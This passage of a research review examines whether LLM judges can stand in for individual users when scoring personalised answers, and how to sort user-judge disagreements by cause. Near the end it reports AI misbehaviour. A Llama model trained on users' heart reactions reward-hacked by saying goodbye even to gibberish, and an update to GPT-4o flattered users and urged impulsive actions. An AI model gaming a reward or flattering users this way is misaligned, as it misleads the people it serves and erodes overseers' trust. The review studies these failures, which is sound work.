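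With these statements, the accuracy of the judge Qwen3-14B on other pairs rose from 66.9% to 72.8%. Three other open models gained 7 to 9 points. About three quarters of Qwen3's gain came from translation and creative writing, and it gained nothing on mathematics or question answering. We would expect this pattern if the statements captured taste. But the baseline judge had no statements, so some of the gain may reflect standards that all three annotators share.

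All three methods start from the user's labels, so they can't replace the user entirely. They save effort only if a few dozen labels can be as useful as hundreds. Putting past judgments in the prompt, as PERSONAJUDGE did with up to eight per person, gained only 1 to 3 points on average.

### When the judge has the preference in writing

LLM judges can agree closely with human annotators when both have explicit criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from real people's questions and a list of what each person wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another to avoid what was on it. Five annotators divided up the 2,830 pairs and scored the answers against the lists. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, also scored them against the lists and gave the same verdict as the annotator on 97.5% of pairs.

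The annotators weren't the people who had asked the questions. They also preferred the answer written to satisfy the list in all but three pairs, so a program that always picked that answer would have agreed with them 99.9% of the time. The 97.5% therefore shows that a judge can check an answer against a list, but not that it can work out what belongs on the list.

In Ma and colleagues' other tests, Gemini 3 Flash picked the intended answer in about 75% of pairs without the list or any information about the user, and in about 98% with the list and the user's history. The difference should be smaller for ordinary pairs, because the test pairs were built to differ on exactly the points in the list.

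Reward models given the user's raw history instead of the true list of criteria did worse than those given no information about the user. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to infer likely criteria from the history. With these criteria, accuracy returned to the level reached with no information and often exceeded it, but remained well below the level reached with the true list. They also tested an adapted version of SynthesizeMe. Adding a persona changed its accuracy by about a point or less with one base model and lowered it by about two points with another. This was a poor test of the method because the data contained only one question per person, and so no past choices by the same user.

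Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, also found high agreement. They wrote profiles of users of the social network Bluesky from their posts, and paired them with requests for advice, ideas and entertainment from URS Bench, a set of real users' queries. Nine graduate students read a profile, a request and two answers, and chose the more personalised and useful answer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time, based on 419 individual judgments.

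Here too, the raters were third parties. They read the same profile as the judge and guessed what a stranger would like, and the stranger hadn't written the request. Some pairs were probably also easy to judge, because the answers came from models before and after training, which had raised their average scores considerably.

The URS Bench researchers also found that a profile can contain too little detail to affect the verdict. In a separate test, they reduced their profiles to categories such as age, gender and birthplace. In 87% of pairs, a language model then predicted the same preference whether the profile was drawn from a real person's posts or invented by another model.

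### When users judge answers meant for them

Results are much weaker when the judge has to predict preferences that people stated themselves. In an early study of the problem, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), Dong, Hu and Collier gave language models of the time short personas and asked them to predict those people's preferences. Agreement was low and inconsistent, and the researchers attributed much of this to personas with too little information.

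They then had the judge report how certain it was. When it was confident, agreement rose above 80% on tasks with two options. A developer could leave the confident cases to the judge and ask the user about the rest. But a judge may be confident mainly where almost everyone would choose the same answer. To find out, the developer would need to compare the judge with an ordinary panel on the same pairs.

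In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could predict the verdicts of 47 podcast listeners who each compared two short lists of episodes recommended for them. GPT-4.1 summarised each person's last 90 days of listening on Spotify as a profile, then made its predictions from the profile and the episode descriptions.

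The judge matched the listener's preferred list 66% of the time. The researchers describe the match as high fidelity, but with 47 people the true rate could be from about 52% to 78%. On individual episodes, its AUC was 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5. Giving the judge the full listening history instead of the profile made almost no difference. All the judges in the comparison had some information about the listener, so we can't tell how much of the 66% came from knowing the person. Listeners said their choices also depended on the host, the tone and whether they already knew the show, and some found that their profiles left these things out.

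The least favourable result comes from *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), which presents MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports to suit the reader. The tool infers a profile from papers a researcher selects, proposes ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and carries out the ones the researcher approves. It did well in tests with simulated users and LLM judges.

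Twenty-one computer science researchers then tried it with their own papers and questions. They were satisfied in 73% of 1,044 judgments. Among the rest, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common kinds of error that their automatic metrics had missed. For example, some profiles generalized a claim about one paper to all of the researcher's work, and some proposed changes strayed from the question.

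The next test was whether judges could catch these errors when asked about them directly. For each output a researcher disliked, the test included two that the same researcher liked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. Four LLM judges saw the same material as the researcher, along with a definition of the error and six examples. None did significantly better than always answering "satisfied" on any of the nine errors.

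A judge with modest skill could easily have failed this test, because some of the sets had fewer than 60 items and, after the correction for multiple comparisons, a judge would have needed roughly 85% accuracy to count as better than the 67% baseline. But the judges scored below the baseline in repeats with fewer examples or a simpler question, so the small sample probably doesn't fully explain the results.

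In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 was prompted as a judge with notes about each participant, but it predicted their strong preferences much less accurately than a model trained on other participants' choices. Much of what GPT-5.2 lacked could therefore be learned from other people. It may have lacked knowledge of how people in general react to personalised answers.

### Rewarding the appearance of personalisation

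Judges seem to be wrong about how much people in general like an answer to sound personal. In *APM*, Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 requests normally, then again with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, although it had no information about any user. GPT-OSS-120B rated how personalised the answers were on a ten-point scale. The instruction raised the average from 1.90 to 8.89, while the same judge's rating of overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

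In that condition the judge had no information about the user either, so it could only go by the tone. When it could check the answers against a list of the user's traits, the pretence raised the score by just 12.5%. With a fuller persona, the score more than doubled, but from a very low base. No people rated these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the bias would make a judge disagree with a real user.

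Asking the judge narrower questions removes most of the problem. In the APM benchmark, the judge rates ten separate traits, such as how casual or persuasive an answer is, and each trait is rewarded according to what the simulated user wants. Across users, a trait is as likely to be unwanted as wanted, so a judge's general liking for it cancels out. Scored in a similar way, the pretending model got 5.42, close to the neutral score of 5.5.

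In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, annotators standing in for the users found 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones. The five models that wrote the answers also judged them, and all five rated the personalised answers higher than the annotators did.

Several open models favoured answers that explicitly mentioned the user's traits, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". These mentions had little effect on the annotators' preferences. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators on this, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the other direction by marking such answers down.

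The best judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, and reward models trained on those ratings reached about 0.3. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another, but noise in the ratings lowers all these figures, so the comparison doesn't show that the best judge is as good as a person. If we treat 0.325 as the reliability of one annotator's ratings, a perfect predictor of the annotators' shared taste would reach √0.325, or about 0.57, against one annotator and about 0.77 against the average of three. The judges therefore missed much of what the annotators had in common.

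Using several judges wouldn't help much, because they make the same mistake of treating too many facts about the user as relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, annotators chose about 20% of the facts about a user as ones that should affect an answer, while the models chose 40–60%. The models agreed more with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) than the annotators did (0.43), but much less with the annotators (0.30). Training a small Qwen model on the annotators' verdicts worked better, raising the share of its selections that the annotators also made from 27% to 61%.

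### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies that checked a judge against people's verdicts. APM is missing because it had no human raters.

| Study | Whose verdict counted | What the judge had | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Annotators, for a stranger | Criteria for the answer | Qwen2.5-32B | 97.5% agreement |
| Li and colleagues (URS Bench) | Students, for a stranger | Written profile | GPT-OSS-120B | 90% agreement |
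| *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* | Annotators, for a stranger | Facts about the user | Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correlation of at most about 0.37 |
| Li and colleagues (SenseJudge) | Annotators, for themselves | Statements inferred from their labels | Qwen3-14B | 72.8% agreement |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Listeners, for themselves | Profile inferred from listening | GPT-4.1 | 66% agreement |
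| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Participants, for themselves | Notes about the person | GPT-5.2 | 58.1% agreement on strong preferences |
| Balepur and colleagues | Researchers, for themselves | Their papers and the tool's output | Four LLMs | No better than a constant guess |

In the two studies with the highest agreement, the raters and the judge worked from the same description of another person, and nobody asked that person for their own judgment. High agreement there means that the raters and the judge interpreted the description in the same way. Agreement was much lower when people judged for themselves and could draw on all their own knowledge and preferences.

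The third study doesn't fit this pattern, because its raters were also third parties with written information, yet the judges did poorly. One likely reason is that facts about a user don't establish what they prefer. For example, knowing that a user is a Java developer doesn't settle whether they want Java examples in an answer about holidays. The tasks also differed. The URS Bench students picked the more personalised and useful answer, often from models of unequal quality, and a majority vote reduced the effect of individual quirks. The annotators in the other study rated which of two answers from the same model they preferred. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters.

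APM's simulated users give a cleaner measure of how much is lost when a preference has to be inferred. APM tested an assistant rather than a judge, but the problem is the same. When the assistant knew the user's strongest preference, its answers beat unpersonalised ones for 74% of users, ignoring ties. When a classifier had to infer the preference from one past conversation, this fell to 60%, but it was 64% with two conversations and 69% with four. A longer history therefore makes up for much of the loss, at least for simulated users with one simple trait.

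Even with a written preference, a judge may not be able to stand in for a real user. In the last stage of MyScholarQA, the researchers had approved written instructions for the report and then rated how well the tool had followed them. The judges had the same instructions but couldn't predict the researchers' complaints, which were most often that the text was too vague or in the wrong format. A judge can detect that a report contains the requested section on metrics, but only the researcher knows how much detail they needed.

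GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the most recent models in these comparisons, and their successors might do better. Unlike the open models, these two didn't tend to reward explicit mentions of the user. But GPT-5.4 was worse than some smaller open models at choosing which facts were relevant, so a model that improves on one part of the problem may not improve on the rest. A stronger model also can't recover a fact that the profile leaves out. Dong, Hu and Collier found that people given the same personas did about as well as the judge, which suggests that missing information was already a large part of the problem in 2024.

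### Trying a description on the invented user

The developer can test this on the invented user's 400 pairs. The user spends ten minutes writing down what they like in an answer, without looking back at their labels. The panel then grades every pair twice more, once with this description and once with a description written by somebody else.

If the user's own description raises the panel's accuracy from 70% to 76%, as the user's earlier labels did, ten minutes of writing helped as much as several hours of labelling. If the other person's description raises it just as much, the improvement doesn't come from knowing this user's preferences. The judges may simply grade better when given some criteria.

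The developer should then repeat the earlier prediction test with the better-informed panel as the baseline. The user's labels may add less than they did before, because the description already covers the habits the user knows about. What they still add would come from preferences the user didn't think to mention. (If a language model writes the description from the user's labels, it must not see the labels in the test set.)

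A description can't help with the roughly 34 disagreements that are slips by the user. It is also unlikely to help where the user's choice depended on a passing circumstance, like the tenant's landlord and his phone. The user could add a line of context to each of those requests, such as "he reads these on his phone". But writing that line may take as long as choosing between the two answers, and the choice would also reflect anything the user forgot to write down.

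## Sorting the disagreements by cause

The invented user and the panel prefer different answers on 120 of the 400 pairs. Training on all 120 would treat a misclick, a preference for short messages and a false belief about oven temperatures as the same kind of evidence. Each needs a different response, so the developer should find the cause of each disagreement before using the labels.

### Six causes

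The pairs in this table are invented.

| Cause | Request | Panel's choice | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Summary of a meeting | Headings and bullet points | The same points in three sentences |
| Private context | Restaurant for six on Friday | A highly rated steakhouse | A plainer noodle bar, because two guests are vegetarian |
| Outcome | Spreadsheet formula for adding up hours | A well-explained formula, which failed when the user tried it | A formula with no explanation |
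| Error by the user | 350°F in Celsius | 177°C | 200°C, because the answer was short and confident |
| Error by the panel | Equal split of a £186 bill among six people | £33 each, neatly laid out | £31 each |
| Chance | Birthday greeting | One of two nearly identical greetings | The other one, but not when asked again a week later |

Extra facts can settle a disagreement caused by private context, but not one caused by taste. A judge told about the vegetarian guests would probably choose the noodle bar, but a judge given every fact about the meeting might still choose bullet points. The text alone can reveal an error by the panel, but not a problem that appears only in the outcome. Anyone can divide 186 by six, but the formula's failure depends on the user's spreadsheet program.

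Many disagreements have more than one cause. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists ten causes, based on pairs of answers from two datasets on which annotators had disagreed. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, format in 20% and 32%, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes from the text, and when three of them sorted the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6 on both datasets). The annotators were also judging strangers' requests, so they had no private context or outcomes to consider. A developer with one user can ask that user to explain a disagreement instead of guessing its cause.

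### Asking the user again

The user judges every disputed pair a second time, with the two answers in the opposite order and without seeing the earlier choice or the panel's verdict. The 100 random repeats that measured the noise already cover about 30 of the 120 pairs, which leaves about 90. The developer should mix in some undisputed pairs so that the user can't tell which pairs are disputed. The developer should also ask whether the user has tried either answer since the first label, because a preference that changes after a failed attempt isn't a slip.

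The earlier estimate of the user's slip rate, 11.3%, predicts how many of the 120 disagreements the user will uphold when asked again. About 86 are real, and the user will repeat 88.7% of those choices, or about 76. The other 34 are slips, and the user will repeat about 4 of them. The user therefore upholds about 80 disagreements in total. The 40 not upheld include about 10 real disagreements, on which the user slipped the second time. Asking a third time about those 40 and taking the majority would recover about 9 of the 10, but would also wrongly count about 3 slips as real.

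Upholding 80 pairs doesn't confirm that the slip rate is constant, because the user also upholds about 80 in the earlier variant, where all the slips fall on the harder half of the pairs. In that variant, only about 69 of the upheld pairs are real.

The developer should set the 40 aside rather than count them as agreements with the panel. Counting them would raise measured agreement from 70% to 80%, although the panel matches the user's stable preference on only 75.8% of pairs. The 280 undisputed labels also contain slips, and about 40 of them would become disagreements if the user judged those pairs again. Correcting only the disputed labels therefore overstates how often the user agrees with the panel.

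*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used a similar procedure to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion. Four annotators labeled how one sentence related to another in 500 cases and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason made sense, without being told who had written it. They upheld 88.6% of their own reasons. One annotator rejected their own earlier reason, which mentioned a speaker who doesn't understand, though the sentences were about Jesuits in Asia. Dropping the reasons that their writers rejected raised agreement among the annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

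The annotators could see the original label while deciding whether to uphold it, which probably made them more likely to do so. The user should therefore choose again before seeing any record of the first choice, and then write one line explaining the new choice.

The reason a user gives may not be the true one. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers compared AI answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had picked. They didn't report the swap in 91% of these cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The workers were judging unfamiliar text and couldn't see both answers while writing, so a daily user may do better. Even so, the developer should keep both answers on the screen and check the stated reason against the user's other choices. A user who says "shorter" should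 also tend to pick the shorter answer in other comparisons.

### Giving the panel the missing fact

If the user's reason mentions something the judges didn't know, the developer adds it to the request and has the panel vote again. The missing information may be in earlier messages, so the developer should first check that the judges received the whole conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) estimates that removing earlier messages materially changes an assistant's answer in 44.7% of cases.

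A changed vote is good evidence that private context caused a disagreement only if the panel wouldn't change its vote for just any added detail. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took vague requests such as "Is coffee good for you?" and had language models invent details about the user, such as high blood pressure. LLM judges and people then compared answers from three pairs of models, with and without seeing these details, which the models hadn't seen when they answered. Seeing the details reversed which model the judges preferred in all three pairs, but didn't reverse people's preference in any. In one pair, GPT-4o's win rate rose from 39% to 54% with the judges but stayed at about 41% with people. People judged only 100 requests per pair, so their results are less certain. The researchers suggest that the judges exaggerate small differences between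 answers because they check each stated detail explicitly.

Judges can also ignore what they are told. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on whether requests were safe. Explaining recent slang and events helped the judges somewhat, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the new information or stated policy conflicted with what they learned in training. Judges may be more flexible about restaurants than about safety. Still, if the panel keeps its verdict after being told the fact, that is only weak evidence that the fact didn't matter.

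A few precautions make the test more reliable:

- Run the request several times with the fact and several times without it, since some verdicts change by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 0% on two of ten questions but 46% on another.
- Try an irrelevant fact as well. If that changes the vote just as often, the judges are reacting to the presence of extra detail.
- Show the two answers side by side. Judges in *PersEvalBench* (2026) told good use of a user's history from bad in 89.0% of pairs when they compared the answers directly, but in only 63.0% when they scored each answer alone.
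- Don't tell the judges which answer the user chose. When Wu openly pressed language models to abandon their own choices, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

### Checking the facts

Someone who doesn't know which answer the user or the panel chose should check the factual claims in both answers by looking up sources, redoing sums and running code. If the user's choice contains an error, the developer shows the user the evidence and asks whether they still prefer that answer. They may have a good reason to, such as not needing the part that contains the error. If they no longer prefer it, the user's mistake caused the disagreement. If the panel's choice contains an error that would have changed a well-informed judge's verdict, the panel was wrong.

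Neither a person's overall preference nor a judge's can replace this check. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors affected people's overall scores much less than refusals to answer. LLM judges often can't look anything up.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared human and LLM verdicts on answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, judged by researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, judged by annotators with PhDs. The human raters could open the cited sources, but the four LLM judges couldn't. For each feature of an answer, Hou and colleagues estimated how much an increase of one standard deviation changed the answer's chance of winning, holding the other measured features constant.

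People preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations. On SciArena, greater variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and more citations lowered it by 3.5. On ResearchQA, variety raised it by 11.7 points and more citations lowered it by 6.5. The LLM judges also favoured variety, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork penalised extra citations by 12.8 points on SciArena, while extra citations had no clear effect on two other judges' choices.

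The clearest difference on ResearchQA was over citations that didn't match the reference list. People penalised these by 10.1 points, and the judges showed no comparable penalty. The judges did react when the researchers tampered with the references, but not in a way that suggests they were checking them. They penalised publication dates changed to wrong past years more than dates changed to future years, although a future year is obviously wrong.

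An LLM fact-checker therefore needs access to the sources. Asking the same judges to guess what the user disliked would not help much, because four judges couldn't reliably spot any of the nine kinds of error that researchers had complained about in MyScholarQA.

### What the 80 upheld disagreements call for

In the invented example, the developer sorts the 80 upheld pairs by their main cause.

| Main cause | Pairs | Evidence | Response |
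|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 36 | No error, missing fact or outcome explains the choice | Correct the panel's score for this user |
| Private context | 22 | The panel changes its vote once it has the fact | Give the judges better context |
| Outcome | 12 | The user had tried the panel's choice before labelling, and it failed | Collect such labels after the user has acted |
| Approval withdrawn | 10 | The user gives up the choice once they see the facts | Exclude the pair |

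The 10 withdrawn choices show that asking again can miss mistakes, because a stable preference can still be mistaken. Someone who believes that 350°F is 200°C will probably choose the same wrong answer every time. Excluding the withdrawn choices prevents the assistant from learning to repeat the errors.

The check found no separate panel errors among these 80 pairs, but a real list would probably include some. The right response is to improve the panel, for example by giving the judges a calculator or a search tool, since that would help every user.

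Disagreements caused by private context shouldn't be used to correct for taste. A program that learned from the restaurant pair might conclude that the user dislikes steakhouses, when the user only had vegetarian guests that Friday. The guests' diet belongs in the user's profile if they come every week, or in the request if they are coming for a single dinner.

The count for taste is probably too high because it includes everything the other checks didn't explain. A disagreement caused by a fact the user forgot to mention would end up in this count, and so might some of the 4 or so repeated slips. The developer can look for habits in the 36 disagreements counted as taste, such as choosing the shorter summary, and check whether those habits predict the user's choices on new pairs. The earlier example assumed that past labels improve prediction by 6 percentage points, or 24 pairs in 400. Taste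 alone could account for a gain of that size.

### Features that judges and people weigh differently

Reading reasons one at a time can miss a small bias that affects many pairs. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate such biases with a statistical model called Bridge. It assumes that a judge's score depends partly on the same preference that people have and partly on features that sway the judge differently:

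z_judge = β × z_human + γ × x

Here z_human is the strength of people's preference for answer A, and x is the difference between the answers on some feature, such as length. β sets the scale of the judge's scores. If γ is negative, the judge gives the feature less weight than people do. In a choice without ties, z_judge is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability for A. Nobody observes z_human directly, so the method finds the β and γ that best predict a set of human labels.

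Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better than answer B, so z_judge is 0.85. Suppose also that A is one standard deviation longer than B, β is 1, and γ is −0.54, the estimate for GPT-4.1 and length on Chatbot Arena. Then z_human is 0.85 + 0.54 = 1.39, and the corrected probability that people prefer A is 80%.

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the model to six judges, using votes on 5,000 Chatbot Arena requests and annotators' ratings of about 2,800 answers from a benchmark called BigGen Bench. On the Arena data, people valued length and creativity more than the judges did, and the judges valued bold text more. These three differences remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and their direction was the same for all six judges. On BigGen Bench, people again valued length more than every judge did. On the technical Arena requests alone, the researchers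 found no significant differences, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

Fitting the model to between 20 and 320 human labels brought the judges' predictions closer to people's verdicts. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the judges' scores, without using any features. This is why the panel-only predictor in the earlier test also learns how much weight to give each vote.

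These estimates also describe people on average. The invented user often prefers shorter answers, so a length correction based on Arena voters would shift the panel's score the wrong way. Even the average varies between datasets. In Hou and colleagues' SciArena data, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers who voted had no clear length preference. On ResearchQA, extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points with people, but only 5.9 to 11.2 points with the three judges that clearly favoured it.

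Differences may be larger when a request reflects one person's needs. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", the informal way people try out models on their own tasks. In a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them daily AI users, 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Respondents most often said that benchmarks missed how well a model fitted their workflow and style.

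The researchers then had six graduate students read a description of the preferences of either a novice or an advanced developer and compare coding answers on that developer's behalf. On ordinary benchmark prompts, the students agreed with LLM judges 89.5% of the time and with one another 94.4% of the time. On prompts rewritten to suit the described user, agreement fell to 50% with the judges and 40% with one another.

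Only 8 of the 32 comparisons used rewritten prompts, and the researchers call those results inconclusive. The rewritten prompts tended to produce longer answers, and some students admitted to skimming long answers. Since the students agreed with one another even less than with the judges, the drop in agreement doesn't show that the judges were at fault. None of the students was the person described, so a fairer test would have people write prompts for their own work and judge the answers themselves.

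## When the user's approval is a poor guide

A label can be informative about a person and still be a bad training target. The ten choices that the invented user withdrew after seeing the facts are an example.

Mistaken beliefs are only one reason a user's approval can be a poor guide. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their labels can make an assistant sycophantic. They also usually label an answer before they know how it worked out. When approval is the reward, training reinforces whatever produces it, including better work, a friendly sign-off or a change in what the user believes.

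### How far people's choices favour agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines whether people preferred agreeable answers in three datasets of human choices between answers. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when an answer endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. A language model judged whether the claims in each request were valid, then scored how agreeable each answer was, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement.

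| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 0.1 points |

Excluding the remaining pairs, in which both answers were equally agreeable, people in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. If the answers didn't differ in any other way, a reward model would fit those choices best by giving the more agreeable one a bonus of about 0.36 points. That is too little to make a bad answer outscore a good one, but an assistant's possible answers to one request are often close in quality, and training would then favour the more agreeable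 one every time.

Most of this preference for agreement is harmless, because the user is often right. The gap for inappropriate agreement is much smaller, and people also avoided answers that wrongly contradicted them. The worst case was invalid claims about moral or personal matters, where Chatbot Arena visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and a slight preference for the less agreeable answer in Community Alignment. The Arena visitors are the closest of the three groups to a daily user, because they had asked their own questions.

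To check that the results didn't depend on one grader, the researchers had two more language models grade 30,823 pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. One graded 24,254 of the pairs and the other 21,017. All three graders found the chosen answers more agreeable on average, but they agreed less about individual answers. On the pairs all three graded, the original grader flagged 42% of answers as inappropriate agreement and the others flagged 31% and 32%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

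People can also prefer sycophancy when discussing their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, even though its answers made them less willing to repair the relationship.

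The sycophantic model also left people surer that they were right. In a daily user, this effect could grow over time, because someone surer of a view will probably give the next agreeable answer a good label too. The experiments were too short to show whether this happens.

### Meta's training on "love" reactions

Meta has trained an assistant directly on its users' approval. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which the company calls a love reaction, and they do so for about one message in a thousand.

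Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones users would give a heart. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. The reward model's average score was a good forecast of the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 over ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

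The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In all three, a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' choices had a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward had a weight of 0.3. Only the weight on hearts differed. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
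| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these scores have no natural zero, so the percentages mean little. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.25 points lower than another should win about 44% of comparisons, a noticeable but moderate loss.

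The "bye" figures show *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. One person who typed gibberish several times got a farewell each time. The researchers saw no such repetition in the moderate version, but its use of "bye" nearly tripled, which looks like a milder form of the same problem.

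Before training, the team had made sure that the heart model didn't simply favour long answers, and answer length barely changed. But the assistant found another shortcut. The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so giving hearts more weight did little to reward accuracy.

These results don't prove that users were worse off. The helpfulness score reflects what annotators like, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may want a warmer tone. Saying goodbye in reply to gibberish is a clearer fault.

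### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

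We can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial individually. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong, according to a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

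OpenAI's usual measurements didn't catch the problem. Results on its automated tests generally looked good, though none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and now says this was the wrong call.

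In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, including a choice of default personalities. So part of OpenAI's response to bad feedback data was to keep listening to users, by collecting better feedback and offering them more choice.

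### Choosing an answer before using it

Approval can mislead even without flattery, because people may be unable to tell which answer will work. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer math and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, people chose which of two plans they thought would help more, then received one of the two at random. The researchers worked out which plan led to faster and more accurate answers, allowing for differences in skill.

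The plan that most people preferred was the more useful one for 52% of math questions and 56% of trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. People who happened to get the plan they had chosen did about as well as those who got the other one, so the mismatch between preference and usefulness can't be explained only by different plans suiting different people.

Some of this failure may come from the test itself. Only about seven people used each plan on average, so the researchers' verdicts on which plan was better must often have been wrong, and no predictor could have matched them all. If many pairs of plans were about equally useful, people also had little difference to detect.

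Still, some individual mistakes were large. For one basketball problem, most people preferred a plan that used a familiar method, but only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer on the first try, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan. Some flaws appeared only when people followed a plan, such as a step that called for a single web search and led to the wrong page.

These people were answering questions the researchers had supplied, so a daily user may be better at judging what will help with their own requests.

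People can also undervalue help that works. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 297 people to each write two workplace briefs with an AI assistant (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, 2026). For the first brief, about half used a version that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before it wrote a draft.

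An LLM judge scored the first briefs from the group with the planning tool 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale than the other group's, a modest improvement. Their second briefs scored 0.07 points higher, although neither group had the tool by then. But after the first brief, the group with the tool had rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale than the other group did, and had felt less in control.

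A developer who trained on those ratings might remove the feature that improved the writing. But the ratings weren't necessarily wrong. People with the planning tool took about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and someone might reasonably decide that a slightly better brief isn't worth the extra time. The user's rating may reflect the extra time, which the quality score leaves out.

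Approval may also be a poor guide to longer-term benefits. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) examined AI prompts that helped people write about gratitude. People who liked more of the prompts tended to report a better experience (correlation of 0.33), but the number they liked was not significantly related to changes in their well-being. The study measured only short-term changes, so it could have missed a slower effect.

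### Why the panel shouldn't simply overrule the user

LLM judges have some of the same weaknesses as users, so a developer shouldn't automatically trust the panel when it disagrees with the user.

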